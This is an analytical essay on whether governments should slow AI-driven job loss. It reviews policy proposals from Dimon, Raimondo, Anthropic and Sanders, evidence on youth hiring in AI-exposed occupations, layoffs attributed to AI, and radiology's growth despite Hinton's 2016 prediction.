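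Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips behind AI, also disputes the premise about new jobs. In Pringle's *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026), he accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs but expects a large net gain in jobs, because more productive companies invest, grow and hire. That is plausible for companies whose customers want much more of what they sell, but it is not a general rule, since Dimon expects JPMorgan to grow with fewer people.

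Gates replies that his critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society. He writes that with so much innovation on the way, "we'll be able to afford a little inefficiency". He would also exempt purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper. This exemption may be hard to apply, because a hospital might make medicine cheaper by replacing its billing clerks with AI.

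The harm from delay also depends on what the government slows. Suppose driverless trucks would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If the government phased them in evenly over ten years instead of allowing them all at once, about 5,000 more people would die. It could instead allow the trucks immediately and limit only the layoffs. Paying two million drivers, say, $60,000 each would then cost up to $120 billion in the first year, and less as drivers left. But a haulage company that must keep paying its drivers has much less reason to buy driverless trucks, so a strict limit on layoffs would slow adoption too, and some of those deaths would still occur. Limiting layoffs without slowing adoption works best when firms can give their staff other useful work or when many of them are about to leave anyway.

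### Competitors that do not slow

At Davos, Dimon named Stripe, PayPal, SoFi and Revolut among the newer companies competing with his bank. "If we don't do our job faster, quicker – yeah, we'll lose, too," he said, according to Banking Dive. A government limit on layoffs that applied to every firm would ease this pressure, which may be why Dimon would accept one while deploying AI aggressively in his own bank.

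Even a rule that applies to every firm may not treat them equally. A new company that starts with AI and a handful of employees has nobody to lay off, so a limit on layoffs would burden only its older rivals. A tax on AI use or a rule requiring a person to approve certain decisions would apply to both.

Laws also stop at the border, and Axios asks how a country could protect its jobs if foreign competitors automate them. The answer depends largely on whether the work can be done from abroad. Child care in Ohio has to be done in person, and trucks that deliver there have to use Ohio's roads, so the state or federal government can set terms for everyone who does that work. But a foreign company can write software or answer calls for American customers. If slowing automation made American firms much more expensive, those customers could switch to the foreign company, and the American workers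 would lose their jobs anyway.

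## Two views that reject a separate brake on job loss

Many people who worry about AI and jobs see little point in a separate brake on job loss. Some would let firms adopt AI as fast as they like and help the workers who lose out. Others think no limit on layoffs can last while AI keeps improving, so they would limit AI itself.

### Raimondo's state experiments

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary and governor of Rhode Island, has called mass unemployment from AI a potential crisis. In 2026 she launched Raise Us, a non-profit that works with governors and employers to test new ways of helping displaced workers. In an interview about the launch, Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), she said of slowing AI, "I don't even know what that means", and asked how anyone could do it globally. She also opposes universal basic income, a regular payment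 to everyone whether or not they work, because she thinks a job provides dignity, purpose and community as well as money.

Raise Us started with about $500 million, some of it from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. It will help pay for experiments, including a form of wage insurance, that Raimondo thinks governors wouldn't risk public money on. She would also like states to let people keep their unemployment benefits while they start a business. Raimondo doesn't know whether a crisis will come, but she wants Congress to be able to copy policies that have already been tested if 15 million people suddenly lose their jobs in three years' time.

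At least one of Raimondo's experiments would slow job loss. She wants tax incentives for companies that retrain and redeploy staff instead of laying them off, which is roughly what Dimon asked for. She reasons that every company suffers in a deep recession but no company can prevent one by holding back its own layoffs, which is close to the externality argument. Her objection to slowing AI doesn't apply to this kind of brake, because the incentives would leave AI development alone.

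### The case for more jobs

Market optimists think workers will need less help than Raimondo expects. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Tawil quotes, wrote, "Technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will." He thinks AI may bring record growth in jobs and wages. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also expects a large net gain in jobs. Both men profit from rapid adoption, though that doesn't make them wrong.

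Part of their case is that people will spend the money AI saves them, which will create jobs elsewhere. Suppose AI cuts a family's bills for insurance, accounting and legal advice by $1,000 a year. The family might spend the savings on home repairs, childcare and restaurant meals, and those businesses would need more staff. Raimondo points out that the United States is already short of nurses, teachers and tradespeople. But the extra spending creates jobs only if it pays for work that people still do. Tawil describes the fear that AI companies and their customers will keep much of the gain and spend it on data centres and more automation.

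Automation can also increase a firm's employment. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018. It found that their employment rose by 23% because they used the machines to make new products. But these firms may have taken business from competitors, so their growth doesn't prove that Finnish workers as a whole benefited.

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about the number of jobs but not about how the change will feel. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, he predicts that AI will change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and that lawyers, consultants and financiers may lose the most status. He also estimates that 40% to 50% of the American economy, including government, health care and higher education, will be very slow to adjust. His forecast therefore depends partly on the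 friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### Waiting for evidence

John Cochrane, who objected to "We Must Act Now", said in a July 2026 podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that he would wait and respond if large job losses appeared. American unemployment was 4.1%, and he saw no sign of AI in the employment statistics. His host, Ryan Bourne, was uneasy about steering AI toward complementing workers, because much of the long-run gain in productivity comes from replacing them.

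Cochrane objects more specifically to limits on layoffs, because companies hesitate to hire people they can't easily dismiss. Protecting existing jobs can therefore make it harder for everyone else to find one. He blames this effect for weak hiring in Europe. His objection is a serious problem for any brake that restricts dismissals, especially since AI already threatens entry-level hiring. It has less force against a tax on AI use, which doesn't make new employees riskier to hire.

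His favourite precedent is the British textile industry. Power looms cut the wages of skilled weavers, but cloth became cheap, so people bought far more of it and the factories hired workers. Tawil cites the same looms as a warning, because they put many thousands of hand-weavers out of work. Both accounts can be true, and the factory jobs would have helped a weaver in his fifties very little.

Waiting for evidence also assumes that governments can act quickly once they have it. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that during the pandemic, American unemployment offices struggled with old computer systems, and many states took months to introduce emergency benefit extensions. Raimondo, who has run a state and a federal department, thinks government is too slow to start from nothing in a crisis.

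### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework in June. In it, the company matches policies to the unemployment rate to try to avoid choosing between acting now and waiting.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
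| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, aid for hard-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| 3 | Above any past peak | Lasting income support, perhaps with a basic income or a public fund that owns stakes in AI companies |

Anthropic says it wants to "buy time" and does not rule out a brake. If disruption reached the second tier, the company would support government rules and incentives that manage how fast firms displace workers, as long as these applied to every firm. The tax credits in the first tier would also slow some layoffs, though Anthropic concedes that they can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

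A brake that starts at 10% unemployment may start too late. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so roughly 8.5 million more would be out of work by the time unemployment rose from 5% to 10%. The official rate also leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for a job. Anthropic recommends watching wages and labour-force participation as well, but it doesn't say what levels of either would trigger action.

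Anthropic is also cautious because some measures that help in a temporary slump could do harm in a lasting one, by tying people's incomes more closely to jobs that are disappearing. It expects to phase out some of its early measures if the third tier arrives. Supporters of a brake rarely discuss how they would end one, though they probably should.

Anthropic has a financial interest in these proposals because it earns more when more firms adopt AI. The public would pay for most of the measures in the first two tiers, and the rules on displacement would apply to firms that use AI rather than those that build it. Taxes on AI use appear only in the third tier, as options to study, although Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share. Cochrane suspects that AI companies favour regulation because it keeps out competitors, and that they advertise AI's power because doing so attracts investors.

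Critics raised a similar suspicion about safety law in October. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that a leaked bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress put the company's business interests first. Anthropic then agreed to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. These criticisms are a reason to look closely at who would pay for each measure and when, but they don't show that the jobs framework is wrong. It would be odd for a company to invent a forecast that makes its own product so unpopular.

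### Why a brake might not hold

Advocates of limiting AI to save jobs draw on arguments from two people who don't reach that conclusion themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2026 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He also thinks new jobs probably won't make up for the losses.

The best evidence for his forecast comes from tests of single tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses tasks from 44 occupations, and the tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Tawil reports that expert judges rated work by GPT 5.4, a model from March 2026, better than or equal to work by people 83% of the time. But Epoch's tests show that even models stronger than GPT 5.4 fall short of an employee on whole assignments. Entry-level jobs may contain more of the tasks that AI does well, but the earlier dates in Amodei's forecast look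 hard to meet.

A rule against layoffs might not slow the job loss he forecasts, even if that loss took the full five years. People leave entry-level jobs quickly, often for a promotion. If a fifth of them leave each year and the employer replaces nobody, the number of entry-level jobs halves in about three years without any layoffs.

Anton Korinek argues that new machines used to leave plenty of work that only people could do, and economic growth raised the demand for it. If AI and robots can do all the new work as well, growth no longer has to raise the demand for people, and labour could become "optional for the economy", as Tawil quotes him. In an interview with the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, Korinek thought it highly likely that AI would match every human cognitive ability within 20 years. He expected society to keep people in some caring, artistic and moral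 roles, but even these would become less important.

Cochrane says that economies find jobs for people in the long run, and that wages are the thing to worry about. If a machine can do someone's work for $500 a year, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that. Cochrane's reasoning is therefore consistent with everyone finding a job but not earning enough to live on.

**The cost gap.** Employers pay no health insurance or payroll tax for AI, and it can work all night. It also gets cheaper. The computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year, according to figures that Tawil cites. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year, an AI system that does the same job costs $40,000, and the system's price falls as fast as its computing needs.

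| Year | Cost of the AI system | Extra cost of keeping the worker | Tax on AI that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 25% |
| 1 | $13,300 | $36,700 | 275% |
| 2 | $4,400 | $45,600 | 1,025% |
| 3 | $1,500 | $48,500 | 3,275% |
| 4 | $500 | $49,500 | 10,025% |

Actual AI prices may fall more slowly than in this example, because firms often switch to newer models that use more computing power. Even so, the example shows why a modest percentage tax on AI could delay replacement only briefly. The argument has a limit, because the extra cost of keeping a worker rises quickly at first but never exceeds the whole wage unless the AI also does the job better. A rich country could afford that for some people for some years, though by year 4 it might be kinder to pay them to retire.

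New companies in law, banking and insurance are trying out "AI-first" designs. In an experiment that Tawil describes, start-ups chosen at random for training in how to use AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This doesn't show that they employed fewer people, since a company that sells more may hire more. Cochrane welcomes the trend because, if AI handles the legal work and personnel management, two people can start a business that once needed a large staff. But such businesses are a threat to employees of established firms, whose employer can keep every promise it made to them and still close because it can't compete.

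### Bills that would limit AI

Senator Bernie Sanders has made the most direct link between jobs and a limit on AI. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), whose findings quote Amodei's forecast. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on several subjects, including policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence". It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. The sponsors say the bill would end a race to "eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Sanders would therefore use a limit on AI to force Congress to protect jobs, and those protections could well include a brake on job loss.

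The better-known Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September, goes further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued before the full text, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would make it illegal to build or use such a system. It would pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need the department's approval to release a model to the public. It would also ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people or modify themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

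The sponsors argued for the ban on grounds of safety and human control, not jobs. It would still affect jobs, because a system that could do nearly all office work would probably meet the bill's definition of superintelligence. But Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and a firm could keep replacing claims handlers with the models it already has. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

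The SAFE AI Act would slow AI without banning it. Two Democrats and a Republican presented it as a safety law in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Under the discussion draft that followed, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into building the models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the first bill to tackle the pace of AI directly, but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which would be mid-2028 even if it passed immediately. Its sponsors want to prevent dangerous accidents and misuse, and a government that wanted to use the same power to protect jobs would probably need a different law.

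### Where the arguments collide

Pausing AI development would not stop job loss, because firms have barely begun to reorganise around today's AI. Anthropic calibrated all three of its tiers to models that already existed or would arrive within about a year. If the company is right that those models could cause serious unemployment, a country that banned more capable ones tomorrow would still have to decide how to respond to the job losses.

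Limits on AI would also delay its benefits for everyone, which Korinek opposes. He told the Complexity Science Hub that one of the biggest mistakes would be not to use AI for tasks where it clearly outperforms people. He would compensate those who lose and share the gains. Raimondo's question about other countries also applies to limits on AI. Sanders's answer is treaties and export controls, but a country that makes its own chips could ignore the export controls. Amodei has said he is "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slow down as well.

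People who want to limit AI have a good reply to Raimondo, which is that workers need jobs to retrain for. A skill that complements AI this year may be one that AI has next year, and mid-career workers can't keep starting again. Supporters of a brake can say much the same, though they expect some occupations to last.

### What would change their minds

Anthropic has already partly answered this by naming the unemployment rate at which it would support rules on the pace of job loss. Cochrane would respond to job losses once he saw them, but by his own account he should watch wages at least as closely. If pay fell in the jobs that AI can do, and displaced workers pushed pay down in care and construction too, the promise of new work would look much weaker even with unemployment at 4%. The useful evidence for Raimondo will come from her own experiments. If people in the trial states find work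 no faster than people elsewhere, support alone isn't enough.

Amodei's forecast runs to early 2031. If entry-level office jobs have fallen by much less than half by then, the argument that AI improves too fast for any brake will have lost one of its main supports. It would weaken further if AI kept getting better and cheaper for several more years while employment in the most exposed occupations held steady. Sanders and Casar could accept all of that and still want to ban superintelligence, because they fear losing control of it.

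Those who favour a brake should watch whether the firms it binds quickly lose customers to new companies with almost no staff. If they do, the brake is protecting jobs at businesses that won't survive. There is little reason to have a brake at all if most people who lose a job to AI find another at similar pay within a few months.

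## What employment data show so far

AI has not yet caused job losses large enough to stand out in national totals. American unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when they had been expected to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

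### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any one time. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compared how employment in each group had changed for workers of the same age since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

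Between 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 jobs held in 2022). Nearly half of that gap is growth that did not happen, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

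In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms, such as a bad year for sales. That figure is not directly comparable with the 19% for June 2026, which comes from a simpler measure that they now prefer. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Almost all of the decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs came from firms hiring fewer newcomers. The rate at which young workers left or lost these jobs fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. A limit on layoffs would not address this kind of displacement.

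Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI, using Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Youth employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation above average on this measure had about 10 percentage points less growth in youth employment, and the effect was smaller for older workers. Where people mostly work with the AI, employment held steady or grew.

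One possible reason for the age difference is that AI does best with knowledge that can be written down and taught in a classroom, which is most of what new graduates offer. Experienced workers also know things they learned on the job, such as how to handle a difficult client. This explanation fits the data, but the economists tested it only loosely.

### Studies that find little change

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University found a broadly stable labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Their study, published in October 2025, examined the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the shares of the most vulnerable occupations should have shrunk. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) attributed that year's weak hiring more to the economy and government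 actions than to automation.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory looked for a rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. They scored occupations by "observed exposure", which counts a task only if people already use Claude for it at work and gives more weight to full automation. They then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no observed exposure. Since late 2022, unemployment in the exposed group has risen slightly relative to the unexposed group, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in exposed jobs from 3% to 6%.

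Massenkoff and McCrory found a sign of weaker hiring among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an AI-exposed occupation in a given month. Workers over 25 had no such decline. The result for younger workers is only just statistically significant. The data come from a government survey and are independent of ADP's records.

In Denmark, researchers can link surveys of individual workers to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and that many workers had new tasks, such as checking AI output. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers could rule out any effect above 2% on earnings or hours, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. Their surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces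 in 11 exposed occupations, according to the abstract of the first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. A later summary under the same title says the results also held for intensive users and early-career jobs.

Small samples are unlikely to explain the Danish result. However, it describes the end of 2024, when firms had chatbots but hardly any AI agents that could finish a task on their own. In a summary from the Rockwool Foundation Berlin, Humlum warned that anyone who watches only headline employment and wages "will miss the transformation already underway".

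Canada's experience is closer to Denmark's. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. In November 2026, Statistics Canada reported little evidence that AI had caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense (*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

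About two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, according to a survey of some 7,000 firms that Genre and Parpais report for the Banque de France. The firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and most firms still use AI only modestly.

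### Why these results can all be right

A large fall in youth hiring can leave a national average almost unchanged. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The gap between 10% growth and an 11% decline is 21 points, so the shortfall is at most 10% × 57% × 21%, or about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, spread over more than three and a half years. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% in the same period.

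Unemployment figures also miss many of the young people affected. The American survey sorts unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation. Others stay in a job they meant to leave, take a different kind of job or go back to university. None of these people would raise the unemployment rate for an occupation such as programming.

| Study | What it measures | Would it detect firms hiring fewer graduates? |
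|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Jobs held by each age group | Yes, at the firms in the sample |
| Yale's Budget Lab | Mix of occupations among all workers | Only if the fall were very large |
| Anthropic | Unemployment, and new jobs among the young | Only in the figures on new jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Pay and hours of workers and workplaces | Partly, through total hours at a workplace |
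| Mehdi and Frenette | Jobs in more and less exposed occupations | Only if the fall were very large |

The studies also disagree on which jobs are exposed. According to the *GPTs are GPTs* scores, AI could help with 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic observed Claude in use for only 33%. A study that uses the first measure counts many workers as exposed whose employers have barely changed anything, which would make any effect look smaller. The second measure could miss tasks that people do with another company's AI.

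The firms in the ADP sample are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in that sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs growing faster, though a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of that. The 19% may be about right for a young person looking for a job in finance or consulting, but it would be unwise to apply it to the whole country.

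### Causes other than AI

ChatGPT's effect on employment is hard to separate from other changes around the time of its release. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, technology companies were slowing their hiring after the pandemic, and a tax change that year made it more expensive to employ software developers. Any of these could have hurt young office workers even without AI.

Higher interest rates make firms borrow and invest less, so they hire less. But the jobs that depend most on cheap credit, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was still about 18 points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and works best for industries that make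 goods, so it may understate the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office jobs.

Occupations exposed to AI boomed in 2020, partly because people could do many of them from home. By the middle of that year, youth employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall brought the exposed jobs back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points came afterwards.

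If over-hiring were the whole explanation, the fall should have stopped there. But the decline began well before ChatGPT's release, and whatever started it may have continued. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study by Tucker, who found less early-career hiring in exposed industries straight after ChatGPT's launch. In Tucker's adjusted data, some of the trend might have begun earlier. The update also describes a study that links AI to higher employment across whole sectors. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers date the fall in youth hiring in the United States and Britain to 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month.

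Fewer jobs for programmers don't explain the gap, because programmers don't make up most of the exposed group. Leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. This also makes the tax change a less likely explanation, because it mainly affected companies that develop software.

**Remote work.** Young people learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer to hire experienced people. Lambert and Schindler, who studied online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring, but it accounts for little of the link in the ADP data. The link also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

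Education is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the gap. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap fell from 18 points to 9. In their other sample, it fell from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically significant. Pandemic school and university closures may have left recent graduates less well prepared. If so, the adjustment is right and AI explains much less of the gap. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

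Some evidence suggests that a weak market for graduates does not fully explain the fall in youth employment in jobs exposed to AI. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, youth employment has grown in the least exposed jobs and fallen in the most exposed. The gap in these occupations extends to workers up to the age of 30, so experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates.

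A general hiring slump can also hurt young people most. CSLS (2026), a research centre on living standards, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring and very little to layoffs. That looks much like the American pattern, but Canada's statistics office doesn't think AI is the main cause. Mehdi and Frenette's possible explanations include the labour market's adjustment after the pandemic, rapid population change and trade disputes with the United States.

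AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in the United States, since none of the other proposed causes explains why jobs disappeared mainly where people hand whole tasks to AI. The fall is also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. But the education results suggest that AI may explain less than half of the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as early indicators, not as proof of cause.

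### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

American employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The total for all of 2025 was 54,836, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

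The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 20,992 in November, more than 16 times the October figure. A few large announcements can cause a jump like that, so one month is a poor guide to the trend.

Technology firms had made most of the earlier announcements, but Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that in November consumer-goods makers and insurers were citing AI and "tying AI and automation to long-term plans" (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest monthly total on record (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

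Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Over four years, a company may be able to make much of that reduction through attrition.

The job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 still amount to less than 0.1% of the American labour force. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% from the year before, though more than half of that drop came from government, which had cut heavily in 2025.

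The count may overstate AI's role because Challenger records the reasons that employers give, and employers may blame AI for cuts made for other reasons, a practice called "AI washing". A company may also cite AI when it lays people off to pay for AI equipment, even though no AI does their work. A layoff plan that runs to 2030 can enter the count years before anyone leaves. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that mass replacement of workers by AI does not appear in the labour data.

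Counts of announced AI layoffs may understate the total because some firms call these layoffs "restructuring" and small firms often dismiss people without announcing it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on unemployment claims in California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees.

Layoff counts also omit hires that firms never made because of AI, and this could easily be the larger omission. Since 2023, when Challenger began to track AI separately, employers have blamed it for 214,218 job cuts, or about 0.13% of the labour force. The hiring shortfall in the ADP sample is up to 1.2% of jobs. If AI caused a tenth of that shortfall, and the same were true nationally, reduced hiring would have eliminated about as many jobs as the layoffs blamed on AI.

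### How fast displacement is moving

Youth employment in exposed jobs has fallen by about 3% a year since ChatGPT appeared. At that rate it would take roughly 21 years to halve. Under Amodei's forecast, entry-level office jobs would halve within five years, which would require a fall of at least about 13% a year, four times as fast. So far the data look more like a 20-year transition than a five-year one, even if AI caused the entire decline.

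That is weak reassurance, because the early part of an S-curve looks slow whatever comes next. But the gap shows no sign of growing faster yet. It grew by about 5.6 points a year up to July 2025 and by about 4.4 points a year after that, while AI improved greatly.

The gap could keep widening even if hiring has stopped falling. Suppose an employer hires 25 people aged 22 every year, so that it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. It then cuts hiring to 20 a year and keeps it there. The number of young workers falls to 95 after one year and 80 after four, when the last of the larger groups has turned 26. A single 20% cut in hiring in early 2023 would therefore widen the gap only until early 2027. If the real gap keeps growing well into 2027, employers have probably cut hiring further.

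The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a dashboard of the ADP figures, so readers can watch for this without waiting for the next paper. Several other changes would also be signs of faster displacement.

| Measure | Position so far | Sign of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from exposed jobs | Down since 2022 | A rise that less exposed jobs don't share |
| Experienced workers | No gap comparable to that of the young | Falling employment in exposed jobs among people in their thirties and forties |
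| Unemployment in exposed occupations | No clear relative rise | A relative rise of a percentage point or more |
| Base pay | Little difference by exposure | Lower pay for new hires in exposed jobs |
| Layoffs attributed to AI | One high month after a quiet autumn | Several high months in a row, in many industries |

The figures on departures and experienced workers' employment matter most in deciding whether to introduce a brake. If departures rose or experienced workers' employment fell only in exposed jobs, that would probably mean AI had begun to displace people with mortgages and specialised careers, who usually find it harder to start again than a 23-year-old does. ADP's pay figures call for some caution because they leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

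A recession would make these data harder to interpret. Layoffs would rise across the economy, and firms might use the downturn to replace workers with AI permanently. Comparing jobs that are exposed to AI with jobs that are not would still help, but the difference might become clear only in the recovery, when some employers resumed hiring and others did not.

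## Radiology: why jobs grew while AI improved

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The New Republic also quotes him as allowing that "it might be 10 years".

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only image analysis, and he now thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. He expects radiologists and AI to interpret most scans together.

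### Jobs, pay and training

The United States has more radiologists than it had in 2016, but estimates of the growth in press reports range from 10% to 17%. The 10% figure is an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer, who was interviewed for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The 17% figure comes from a study of doctors enrolled with Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans (Imaging Technology News, 2024). Yale researchers used a different federal file and found 12% growth over a slightly earlier period, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

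| Who is counted | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists enrolled with Medicare | 2014–2023 | 30,723 | 36,024 | +17% |
| Practising radiologists in a federal health workforce file | 2010–2022 | 34,328 | 38,306 | +12% |
| Active radiologists, narrower definition | 2021–2024 | 27,197 | 28,618 | +5% |

The last row uses figures from the Association of American Medical Colleges, including the 2024 count in Becker's Physician Leadership's *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties*. The association's count fell by 2.4% between 2016 and 2021, so on this measure the total growth since Hinton's remark is only about 3%. The Medicare count is probably the best guide, because doctors have to enrol to bill the programme. But none of these counts measures hours worked. The Yale researchers also found that the number of radiologists per 100,000 people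 rose only slightly, from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022.

Radiologists' pay has risen. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts the average for 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so purchasing power grew by about 10%. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports on another survey, which puts average pay at about $610,000 and the rise in 2025 at 6.6%, compared with 2% for all physicians.

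Employers are also struggling to hire. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a recruiting site's count of 7,469 open job advertisements in May 2026, about one for every five radiologists, though some jobs may appear more than once. Hospitals offered 33% more training posts in 2025 than in 2010. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that they offered another record number in 2026, but fewer people applied.

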